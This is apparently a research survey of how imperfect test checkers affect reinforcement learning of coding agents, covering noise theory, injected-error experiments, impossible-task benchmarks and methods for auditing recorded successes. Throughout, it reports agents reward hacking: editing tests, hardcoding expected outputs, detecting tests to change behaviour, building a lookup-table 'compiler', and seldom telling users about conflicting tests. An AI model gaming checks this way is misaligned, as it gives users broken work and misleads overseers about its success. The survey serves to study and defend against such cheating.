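Suppose a checker accepts invalid attempts at rate a and rejects valid ones at rate b, and its errors are random, depending only on whether an attempt is valid. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected reward is then a + (1 − a − b) times the true reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant a. The remaining signal points in the same direction as the signal from a perfect checker, but is only 1 − a − b times as strong.

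This no longer holds if the checker passes some kinds of wrong answer more often than others. Suppose that 40% of an agent's attempts are valid, 12% use a shortcut and 48% contain ordinary mistakes, and that a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The table gives the average reward for each kind of attempt minus the overall average. In the last column, the checker passes every shortcut and no ordinary mistake. a is still 0.2, because shortcuts make up a fifth of the invalid attempts (12% out of 60%).

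| Kind of attempt | Share | Perfect checker | Random errors | Same a and b, but only shortcuts pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 40% | +0.60 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Shortcut | 12% | −0.40 | −0.28 | +0.52 |
| Ordinary mistake | 48% | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.48 |

Random errors multiply every entry by 0.7. In the last column, training reinforces the shortcut more strongly than valid work, even though an audit of the error rates would not distinguish the two checkers. The error rates also change as the agent learns. Once the agent stops making ordinary mistakes, every remaining invalid attempt is a shortcut, so a rises from 0.2 to 1 and 1 − a − b falls to −0.1.

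In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised version of GRPO in which invalid attempts die out if 1 − a − b is positive and take over if it is negative, while at zero training has no direction. They saw the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise.

In their analysis, random noise affects how long learning takes but not where it ends. Real training runs stop after a limited time, however, so the delay lowers accuracy. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) list the scores from Rad and colleagues' experiment as 20.8 with a clean checker and about 15 with 1 − a − b at 0.3. They also note that the factor is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the signal again. This hardly matters in the worked case,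 because the standard deviation is 0.49 with the perfect checker and 0.50 with either faulty one.

### Experiments that inject random noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error a model's training can tolerate. They trained models on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, each with three unit tests, and flipped some of the test results before computing the reward. They graded the trained models on 90 other problems without flipping any results.

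The results for one group of attempts form a grid, with a row for each attempt and a column for each test. The researchers compared four patterns for flipping these results and redrew the flips each time the model was given a problem. The table gives the final validation reward, roughly the average share of tests passed, when 10% of results were flipped.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
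|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean checker) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole grid | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every attempt | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One attempt, on every test | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping a whole grid reverses the advantage of every attempt in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the clean one, the same factor as before with a = b = p. The other patterns have the same expected reward, but flips to individual attempts also scramble the ranking inside a group and appear to do more damage, although most of these rows come from one or two training runs.

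The title's claim comes mainly from the whole-grid pattern, the mildest of the four. With Qwen3 8B, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean score at the noise rates tested up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% noise and above, it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is wider than the small differences at lower rates, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points below the clean score to 1.8 points above it.

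At 40% noise, pass@1 fell to 0.756, compared with 0.814 with the clean checker, but pass@16 was unchanged. Random noise can therefore leave a model able to produce valid successes but less likely to repeat them.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and 0.900 with the real tests. Each comparison used one training run, and the judges differ in how often they err and in what way, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

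#### Correcting for known error rates

If a and b are known, one can undo random errors on average. Cai and colleagues replace the reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the worked example, the correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.14 and for a failure to −0.29, so that valid attempts again average 1 and invalid ones 0. Programmers have to apply it after GRPO's normalisation step, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

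The correction also amplifies random variation when 1 − a − b is small, and a is often hard to measure. Cai and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only b. It gives each pass a weight of b and each failure a weight of b − 1, so valid attempts average zero and invalid attempts average −(1 − a − b). The agent learns by moving away from invalid work. They estimate b during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers the main checker rejected.

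On mathematics problems with artificial noise, both corrections brought models close to the results of clean training, and the second was more stable under heavy noise. The proofs assume that errors do not depend on an answer's content. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption in some ways and found that the corrections still helped. However, a correction based on an average error rate cannot remove the bias in the last column of the table above, because both checkers there have the same a and b.

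### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) injected errors of this kind. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals, a task for which a program can always compute the true answer. The faulty checkers followed fixed rules, such as accepting any response that contained a certain word.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. False positives were much worse. When the checker accepted every response containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, and its true accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, compared with 85.6% after training without checker errors. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

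The model still did the arithmetic after writing "Certainly", but to use "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Reinforcing that behaviour destroyed its arithmetic skill because the behaviour conflicts with getting the right answer.

The checker's initial false-positive rate did not predict whether training would collapse or plateau. A checker that accepted near misses asymmetrically around the correct answer could cause a collapse, while a symmetric one with a higher error rate led only to a plateau. A better predictor was how often the model initially produced the trigger for a false pass, multiplied by the extra reward the trigger earned. A word that triggered a false pass only half the time earned too little extra reward to dominate the model's outputs.

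#### Fuzzing a checker

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested checkers for mathematics, tool calls and code by fuzzing, a common way of finding faults by bombarding a program with awkward inputs. Each checker had a strict version and a version with deliberate but realistic bugs. For example, the buggy mathematics checker took the first number anywhere in the response as the answer, and the buggy tool-call checker checked that the required fields were present but ignored their values. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of generated wrong answers for mathematics, 87% for tool calls and 56% for code, while the strict versions accepted none.

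Ray then used two methods to test whether reward alone would lead an optimiser to the bugs. The first kept and mutated high-scoring answer templates. The second was a very small form of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable number for each template in a fixed pool. The table gives its final results.

| Task | Checker used for reward | Average reward | Correct, according to the strict checker |
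|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Buggy | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | Strict | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Tool calls | Buggy | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Tool calls | Strict | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If every draw had the average chances in the first row, five draws in a row would all pass 87% of the time and all be correct about 0.01% of the time. Re-running this system would therefore make it look very dependable.

These results provide only limited evidence about language models, because the pool already contained templates that exploit the bugs, and random search found one within two queries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials. A neural model would have to come up with such answers itself. Fuzzing still takes few resources and can find bugs before training starts. For instance, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate in mathematics from 83% to 23%.

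### A real test suite with real gaps

Egashira and Ray chose their bugs, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the gaps in MBPP's original tests, which people train on. These tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs, and accept the same ones every time. A later project added about a hundred more tests per problem.

Zhang registered the main analysis in advance and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in two sets of runs. One set rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and the other for passing only the added ones. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, with the same 250 training problems, random seeds and computing budget, so any systematic difference should come from the tests. Zhang then used the added tests to grade both sets of models on 292 new problems.

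Training on the leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points but barely affected performance on new problems. The models trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss, and the result was well within that limit. The same held for two other small models.

This null result needs careful interpretation because training improved the models by only about two points on the new problems, which left little gain for a bad checker to reduce. A loss of 0.7 points would be about a third of that gain.

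However, the gaps did make the reward a less reliable measure of success. Zhang sampled 16 programs per training problem before training and marked a problem as leaky if any program passed the original tests but failed the added ones. On leaky problems, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts during training failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang then examined all 2,821 such attempts and confirmed 48% of them as wrong programs, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. In many of the rest, the added tests were at fault.

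The model did not seem to learn to exploit the gaps. The share of false positives stayed flat through training and again in 800-step runs with two of the models, although one of those tests was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. In an exploratory analysis, the main model improved less on new problems of the leaky type, but the second model showed the opposite.

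Zhang's explanation is based on how GRPO compares attempts within a group. When a group contains both a valid pass and a false one, they earn the same advantage, so training doesn't favour either. Only groups in which every pass is false push the model purely towards wrong programs, and these made up 12% to 14% of the groups with any pass. The wrong programs were also specific to their problems, so reinforcing them plausibly taught the model little it could misuse on other problems.

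### Why the verdicts differ

Plesner and colleagues conclude that an imperfect checker can be good enough, while Egashira and colleagues show a case where one destroyed a model's ability. These results mostly do not conflict, because they involve different kinds of error. Errors made at random on each check average out over many attempts. A fixed rule such as "accept anything with *python* in it" rewards the same behaviour on every problem, so the model can learn that behaviour once and use it everywhere.

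Zhang's experiment falls between them. Its errors are systematic, so they do not average out, but each one rewards a particular wrong program on a particular problem. This suggests that a recurring false positive can take over only if the model already produces it fairly often, it earns more reward than honest attempts, and the same trick works across many tasks. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The earlier shortcut calculation, in which tampering took over, assumed an exploitable error.

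The researchers also differ in what they count as correct. Plesner and colleagues' "error-free" grading uses the same kind of short MBPP test suite that Zhang calls leaky. They acknowledge that a finite set of tests cannot establish correctness. Some successes in their clean baseline are therefore probably false positives too.

Some disagreement remains even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although 1 − a − b was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Audits of actual training sets are needed to determine which kind of error real checkers make, because experiments with injected errors cannot show this.

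### Tasks on which every pass is false

Researchers can also study false positives in agents that are already trained. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the unit tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written request. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. The agent is instructed to follow the request, not to edit the tests, and to stop if the tests are flawed. Any pass is therefore a false positive, so nobody has to judge the code to identify one.

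The researchers checked for faulty changes by running the altered SWE-bench tests on the developers' solution and on the unchanged code. They dropped a task if either passed, which left 349 tasks in each version. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off versions of self-contained programming problems, it passed 2.9%.

Some agents edited the tests. Others recognised the test's input and returned the expected value, or counted calls to a function so that it could return two different answers. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text.

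These rates depend heavily on the set-up:

- **Instructions.** On the conflicting version of the self-contained problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, a similar change only cut it from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When agents could flag a task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%.
- **Retries.** Allowing several submissions raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%.
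- **Access to tests.** Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, possible tasks.

The last point matters for training. In the Paginator task, for example, the agent never sees the tests, so it could not use most of these methods. ImpossibleBench measures what an agent does when it can see a check that it cannot honestly pass, and the share of false positives among an agent's ordinary successes could be much lower than the cheating rates measured there.

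#### Newer models

GPT-5 is an old model, and newer ones differ sharply. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a similar test with 20 impossible coding tasks, each attempted once under six combinations of conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 combined attempts, and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts. It followed the instruction not to edit the test file, but rewrote its solution to satisfy the contradictory test, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those 103 cases.

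GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas in the same study, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does on tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 120 attempts, which is good evidence that it rarely cheats on these tasks. If the attempts were independent, however, the result would still be compatible with a cheating rate of up to 2.5%, and the 20 tasks cover few of the situations in which an agent might cheat.

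Newer models sometimes exploit shortcuts more often than older ones. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues to a shortcut in tasks such as working out where a photograph was taken. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of these clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on more of those they found. Greater ability can make an agent better at finding exploits as well as at doing the task.

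None of these studies compares a model before and after its reward training, so they cannot show whether that training caused the cheating or its absence.

### Hidden tests for large programs

Contradictory tests catch deliberate or careless compliance with a bad check, but they cannot show how often an agent passes a reasonable check with a program that does not work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests of individual features and can run them as often as its budget allows. Hidden tests combine the same features. In the database task, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test uses all three in one query.

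The score is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. A reference program passes both sets, so a gap does not simply mean that the hidden tests are impossible to pass.

Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden scores. Large gaps were more common on larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

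The most striking case involved a C compiler. Codex, with GPT-5.2-Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software discarded it because the table scored higher. Selecting the best score therefore replaced partly valid work with an exploit, even without any training.

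Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never made them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates reward hacking, but much of it looks like unfinished or poor engineering that the visible tests didn't catch. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with poor engineering.

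Adding visible tests that combine features cut the database gap from 35 to 9 points, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points and several others hardly changed. This suggests that missing tests were not the only problem. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far a visible pass rate overstates quality, but a weaker measure of how often agents try to cheat.

### What a second run would add

Most of these designs grade validity once, after training or at the end of an attempt. They can classify a success as valid or invalid, as in the earlier table, but few can distinguish repeatable successes from lucky ones. For example, GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on conflicting tasks could mean that it cheats every time on about half of the tasks or about half the time on all of them.

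| Design | Cells it can fill |
|---|---|
| Random noise (Plesner and colleagues, Cai and colleagues) | Valid column. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k gives a partial split between sound skill and lucky solutions. |
| Fixed triggers (Egashira and colleagues) | Both columns, because the true answer is known. The learned triggers point to stable exploits, without a per-task count. |
| Leaky test suite (Zhang) | Both columns, with some evidence of repeatable false positives. |
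| Fuzzing and small-scale optimisation (Ray) | Stable exploits, in a toy setting. |
| ImpossibleBench | Invalid column only, with stable and lucky exploits combined. |
| SpecBench | Both columns, with repeatable and lucky results combined. |

A few results provide some evidence about recurrence. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided cheating in only 17 of its 120 attempts, so it must have cheated under all six conditions on at least 3 of the 20 tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks, with three runs of each model-task pair, and found that tasks with more variable rewards tended to draw hacking attempts from more models. However, with only three runs per pair, a hack that occurs half the time would be missed entirely in one of every eight sets of runs, on average.

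Zhang's data come closest to covering the whole table. Thirteen problems were among the twenty largest sources of false positives in all five training runs, so repeated training exploited the same gaps in the checker. On the most persistent of these problems, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so a search for repeated code would have missed the recurring false success. Zhang also sampled eight programs for every new problem at each checkpoint. The published results give averages, but counting how many of the eight programs passed each set of tests on each problem would show which successes are both valid and repeatable.

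## Audits and replays of recorded successes

In the experiments with faulty checkers, researchers could recognise false passes because they had introduced the errors themselves or held back a better set of tests. Engineers reviewing passing attempts from a real training run have neither known errors nor better tests, but they can still check each success in four ways, starting with the one that takes the least work.

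| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same result again | Finished work, checker | Nothing but the new run of the checker | An unstable checker |
| Replay the recorded actions | Agent's actions, checker | The environment, rebuilt from scratch | Something missing from the record, such as a leftover file or an outside service |
| Grade with stricter tests | Finished work | The checker | An invalid success, or a faulty new test |
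| Continue from a saved midpoint | The first part of the attempt | The agent's later choices | A success that needed luck after that point |

The order matters because an unresolved problem at one step makes the next step's result hard to interpret. If a checker passes the same patch only nine times in ten, a replay may fail because of the checker rather than the recorded actions. The order is easy to follow for patches, which are small files that anyone can apply and test again. After a command-line task, the finished environment often no longer exists, so the engineer has to replay the actions first and then run the checker several times on the rebuilt environment.

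*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates two questions about any verdict: whether the checker ran properly on the intended work, and whether it can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Regrading the same result addresses the first question, and stricter tests address the second.

### Grading the same result again

A checker that is rarely wrong can still record many false successes if the agent usually fails. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 200 do the task, and the checker gives the wrong verdict at random on 5% of gradings. It passes 190 valid attempts and 40 invalid ones, so 17% of the recorded successes are false. Grading the recorded successes again removes about 38 of the 40 false ones and about 10 valid ones. This shrinks the set by 21%, about four times the checker's error rate.

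An engineer who regrades only the passes will miss the 10 valid attempts that failed the first time, so she should also regrade a sample of failures. Real instability is probably less evenly spread than in this example, because Golubev and colleagues found it only in particular tasks.

There is little evidence on how often verdicts change. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, graded patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks a second time and found no disagreement in 46 repeats, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 6.3% at 95% confidence. They had planned to grade everything twice if the rate exceeded 3%, but ruling that out at the same confidence would take 99 repeats without a disagreement. Their software also stored each verdict and reused it for identical patches, so one chance error in grading could have affected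 several attempts.

Sometimes the error comes from the system that runs the tests. Shen and colleagues discarded and repeated 182 runs in their main experiment because a memory monitor or the operating system had killed processes, which happened 327 times. Most of the discarded runs came from one task where the most natural wrong fix creates an endless loop. Some were probably real failures, so discarding them may have made the agent look better on that task, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

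Running the checker on a known correct solution is an easy way to find a broken set-up. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, dropped one of the first 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the developers' own fix failed on it. Without that check, any failure on the task would have looked like the agent's fault.

### Replaying the recorded actions

Rajan also provides the most direct measurement of whether recorded successes pass again when replayed. Rajan re-executed the recorded actions from 147 passing attempts by eight entries on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of these, 142 (97%; 95% confidence interval 92% to 99%) passed the same checker again. The attempts covered only 22 tasks, most of them chosen because their tests check little of what the instructions ask for, and loose tests may be easier to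 pass again.

Luo and colleagues reported that 98% of 2,549 replays produced a usable verdict. This figure measures only coverage, because a usable verdict could be a pass or a fail. Most were probably fails, because the agents' first complete solutions were correct only 32% of the time on average. Coverage ranged from 96.5% to 99.6% across the ten agents.

Luo and colleagues' verdicts also show that when an agent checked its first complete solution and found no fault, the solution was correct only 52% of the time on average. Passing the agent's own tests is therefore weak evidence of success, and an auditor should not rely on it.

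Shen and colleagues applied a much stricter standard. After every replayed step, they compared the output, changed files and return code with the recorded ones, and rejected the trajectory at the first mismatch. Their software ignored irrelevant differences, such as timestamps, temporary file names and memory addresses. Even so, only 70 of 94 trajectories (74%) matched throughout. The other 24 printed values that change from run to run.

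The gap between 97% and 74% reflects different agents and tasks as well as different standards. Many replays that print something different would still end in the same verdict, so an engineer who only wants to know whether a success can be reproduced can compare verdicts. She needs the stricter comparison of outputs if the agent will continue from the rebuilt state, because a small difference could change what it does next.

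#### Which steps a success depends on

*VERSE* includes a replay study of about 300 software tasks from the SWE-rebench collection. Each task came with one successful and one failed trajectory by the same agent. The researchers removed steps from a trajectory, executed the remaining steps in a fresh container and then let the agent continue, so the results reflect both the replayed steps and the agent's new ones.

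For 87.6% of 299 successes, a reduced set of steps still led to a pass. The median successful trajectory needed 4 of its 127 steps. A step is a single message, and the task description counts as one, so a trajectory cut to four steps leaves nearly all the work to the agent. The 87.6% is therefore not a replay rate, and some of these passes may differ little from successful fresh attempts.

The study also altered a single step in each of 297 successful trajectories, introducing a fault such as a corrupted argument or a deleted edit. Each trajectory first had to pass again when replayed unaltered. The collection held only about 300 successes, so nearly all must have passed this replay, although the agent could still make repairs at the end.

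Of 3,868 such faults, 35.7% turned the success into a failure. Faults in tool calls, logic or edits did so 44% to 50% of the time, and faults in the context only 6.7%. Two faults together caused failure in 81% of cases. Chance may explain some of these failures, because an agent that continues by itself could fail even without a fault, and the baseline was only one passing replay per trajectory. But the differences between kinds of fault are too large to be mainly chance, and they suggest that losing some context is much less likely to undo a success than a wrong command is.

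### Finding wrong patches that pass

A success that passes regrading and replay can still be wrong, because both use the original checker. Rajan audits that checker for gaps by trying to get wrong patches past it.

A language model acts as the attacker. It receives the written request, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and it proposes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. The audit runs the more promising patches against the real tests, then removes any passing patch whose changed lines match the developers' fix.

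For the rest, a second model writes a short program, called a probe, that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks which inputs the written request describes. The probe runs twice on the developers' fix to remove inputs with unstable results. It runs once on each passing patch. Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the developers' fix.

The audit covered 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The last column uses a stricter definition and counts only differences on inputs that the request describes.

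| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Different on a described input |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the developers' fix, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One wrong patch returned the literal text "memoryview" for any memoryview input. Another detected which tests were calling it and changed its behaviour only in those tests.

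Comparing each patch with the developers' fix kept genuine fixes from being counted as exploits. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 tasks, but on three of them every passing patch was the developers' fix. Without the comparison, the hackable share would have been 28.6%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see the developers' fix, 31% of its supposed exploits matched it, perhaps because that fix is often the shortest passing patch or because the model had memorized it from its training data.

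The tasks come from only two Python projects, astropy and Django, and a patch that behaves differently may still be a valid alternative. The 22.4% hackable share also depends on the attacker. Most importantly, it measures what the tests allow, not how often ordinary agents submit such patches.

### Wrong fixes among recorded passes

Rajan applied the same probes to attempts that developers had already used for training. SWE-smith, a project that makes programming tasks by adding bugs to working code, released records of 5,016 passing attempts that its developers had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model was trained to imitate successful attempts, not by reinforcement learning, but the tests served the same purpose because only attempts that passed them entered the training set.

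Rajan recovered the patches from 3,973 trajectories and set aside 280 that matched the real fix. The audit covered one of the remaining patches for each task in 12 projects and produced results for 873. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the request.

That figure is an upper bound on wrong fixes of this kind, because many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. Two models, and no human, labelled the 169 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of them to be wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. The second model agreed on 56 of those and marked 32 more as wrong, so both models called 6.4% of the 873 wrong, and at least one did so for 10.5%.

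Some of the wrong fixes were clearly exploits. One detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Others were dangerous omissions, such as dropping a login service's requirement for an encrypted connection.

The next table compares SWE-smith with R2E-Gym, another public training set for software repair, and with the DeepSWE patches, a set of passing submissions by five of the highest-scoring models on a public leaderboard.

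| Passing work | Patches probed | Different on a described case | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training set | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym training set | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard | 1,344 | 542 (40.3%) | 12 (0.9%) |

The leaderboard patches differ most often but have the lowest rate of wrong fixes, partly because Rajan used a stricter rule for them. Two models had to flag a patch as wrong, which left 47. A stricter review then confirmed 12 as wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. The 0.9% rate is therefore a lower bound.

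Rajan contrasts this audit with TestJack, another from 2026, which rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. TestJack writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate, and keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. The two audits used different models and attempts, which may explain part of the gap. Another plausible reason is that a new test can fail a patch merely for behaving differently from the reference, and 43.5% is close to the 40.3% of patches that differed in Rajan's audit before any review. If so, most of the disagreement is about which differences count as errors.

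In a sample of 384 rewarded attempts from another training collection, Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan found nine wrong fixes (2.3%). Two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes that the original developers had submitted with the fix, so a patch could ignore the request and still earn the full reward. Of the 142 Terminal-Bench 2 attempts that passed again on replay, four were wrong (2.8%). In one, the agent had to write a program that draws random samples from a given distribution. The program failed on skewed distributions, but the checker tested only a symmetric one.

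### Stricter tests need auditing too

A test added to close a gap found in an audit may itself be wrong. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would reject the wrong patches, and ran each one on the developers' fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected that fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one checked for the opposite of the behavior described in the function's documentation.

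An auditor who used such tests without checking them would reject much valid work and might blame the agent. Running each test on a known correct solution prevents this, but a useful test must also fail on the wrong patch. Rajan had a language-model judge predict whether each test would reject its target. The judge endorsed 61 tests that could be checked by running the code, and it was right about 31 of them. Of the rest, 14 failed on the correct patch and 16 passed on both patches. In one configuration, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

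The numbers are small and the model that wrote the tests is old. Later in the same work, Rajan produced tests that passed on the correct solution and failed on the wrong one for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Model-written tests can therefore be useful if someone first runs them on both the correct and the wrong solution.

In 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases, the agent's patch followed the written request more closely than the reference solution did, so a test modelled on the reference could reject the better patch. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject correct solutions.

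The auditing software also needs checking. Some of Rajan's repair runs read the wrong patches from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches that the new tests targeted were not the ones the audit had confirmed. The software raised no error. This violates Jarmak's first condition, that the checker runs on the intended work.

Benchmark tasks can remain hackable even after extensive repair. The SWE-bench Pro V2 maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in the earlier version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted each of 100 sampled tasks twice, once with access to the tests and once without, and still found a hack for 23 of them.

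Rajan used a different method for scientific tasks, where the result is a set of numbers or a map instead of a patch. Rajan damaged the reference results in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the real checkers on them. On 5 of 40 tasks, the checker accepted a clearly wrong result. One checker passed a table whose required locations were all missing values. An AI agent told to cheat the checkers had finished four of these five tasks without finding a way to do so, so the two methods expose different gaps.

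### Continuing from a saved midpoint

By this stage the engineer knows that a success is valid and that its recorded actions work, but not whether the agent would choose those actions again. A fresh attempt tests the whole sequence of choices, while a continuation keeps the first part of the recorded attempt fixed and lets the agent make the remaining choices again.

Let V be the agent's chance of success if it continues from a given point. At the start, V equals p, the chance of success on a fresh attempt. By the end of a successful attempt, V is 1, so the changes in V along the way add up to 1 − p, or 0.7 if p is 0.3. In the Paginator task, for example, V might jump from 0.35 to 0.9 when the agent decides to search the whole directory. Most fresh attempts would then fail because they miss that decision. If V instead stayed near 0.3 until the last few steps, the agent got lucky in those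 steps.

Shen and colleagues estimated V along 47 failed attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B, using 15,576 continuations. The largest drop in V typically came 28% of the way through an attempt. In 35 of the 47 attempts, it came at or before the agent's first edit, usually at a step where the agent was only reading. The study did not run continuations from successful attempts, so it is not known whether successes are also decided this early.

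Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for this procedure. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed attempt. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 64 of the 95 marked steps tested. In the *VERSE* study, a model that read trajectories with one planted fault identified the exact step only 37% of the time.

However, continuations take a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 per trajectory, and in simulations their full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. With eight continuations from one point, an estimate of V near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.18. For a recorded success, testing three or four points with more continuations at each may be enough. The turn limit also matters, because an agent that continues from step 60 has fewer steps left. In this study, 31% of continuations ran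 out of steps.

#### Agreement between continuations

An auditor might run continuations in pairs and count how often their outcomes match. Like outcome consistency, this measure does not distinguish steady success from steady failure. Two continuations agree 82% of the time whether V is 0.9 or 0.1.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, found an extreme case of a related problem. They started from 12 saved states of failed command-line attempts and tested three ways to recover: retrying, checking the work first, or handing over to another agent. Three models each tried every method eight times from every state, 864 runs in total.

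Xu and colleagues compared which method was best in separate sets of runs. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, two sets with one run per method agreed 85.4% of the time, but the winning methods succeeded in only 1.4% of later runs. Whenever the sets agreed, all three methods had failed and so tied for best. More than half of the 864 runs failed before the checker could judge any work, because the model did not follow the recovery procedure. Agreement between repeats is therefore evidence of repeatable success only when the success rate is also reported.

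Continuations can also supply training data. *Davinci-Tool* returns a model to a saved point, samples alternative decisions and trains the model to prefer those that led to a verified success. This raised the model's score on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, from 85.1 to 88.2. If each decision gets only a few continuations, some of these preferences will reflect luck.

### An invented example: 100 recorded passes

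Suppose an engineer has 100 recorded passes, each from a different task, and runs the first three tests on each pass, followed by one fresh attempt at the task. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Tested | Lost | Left | Conclusion that the loss supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same result again | 100 | 3 | 97 | The checker is unstable on these three tasks. |
| Replay the recorded actions | 97 | 6 | 91 | The record or the rebuilt environment lacks something that these six successes needed. |
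| Grade with stricter, audited tests | 91 | 9 | 82 | These nine passes were false positives. |
| Make one fresh attempt, graded with the stricter tests | 82 | 18 | 64 | The agent's chance of valid success is below one on these 18 tasks. |

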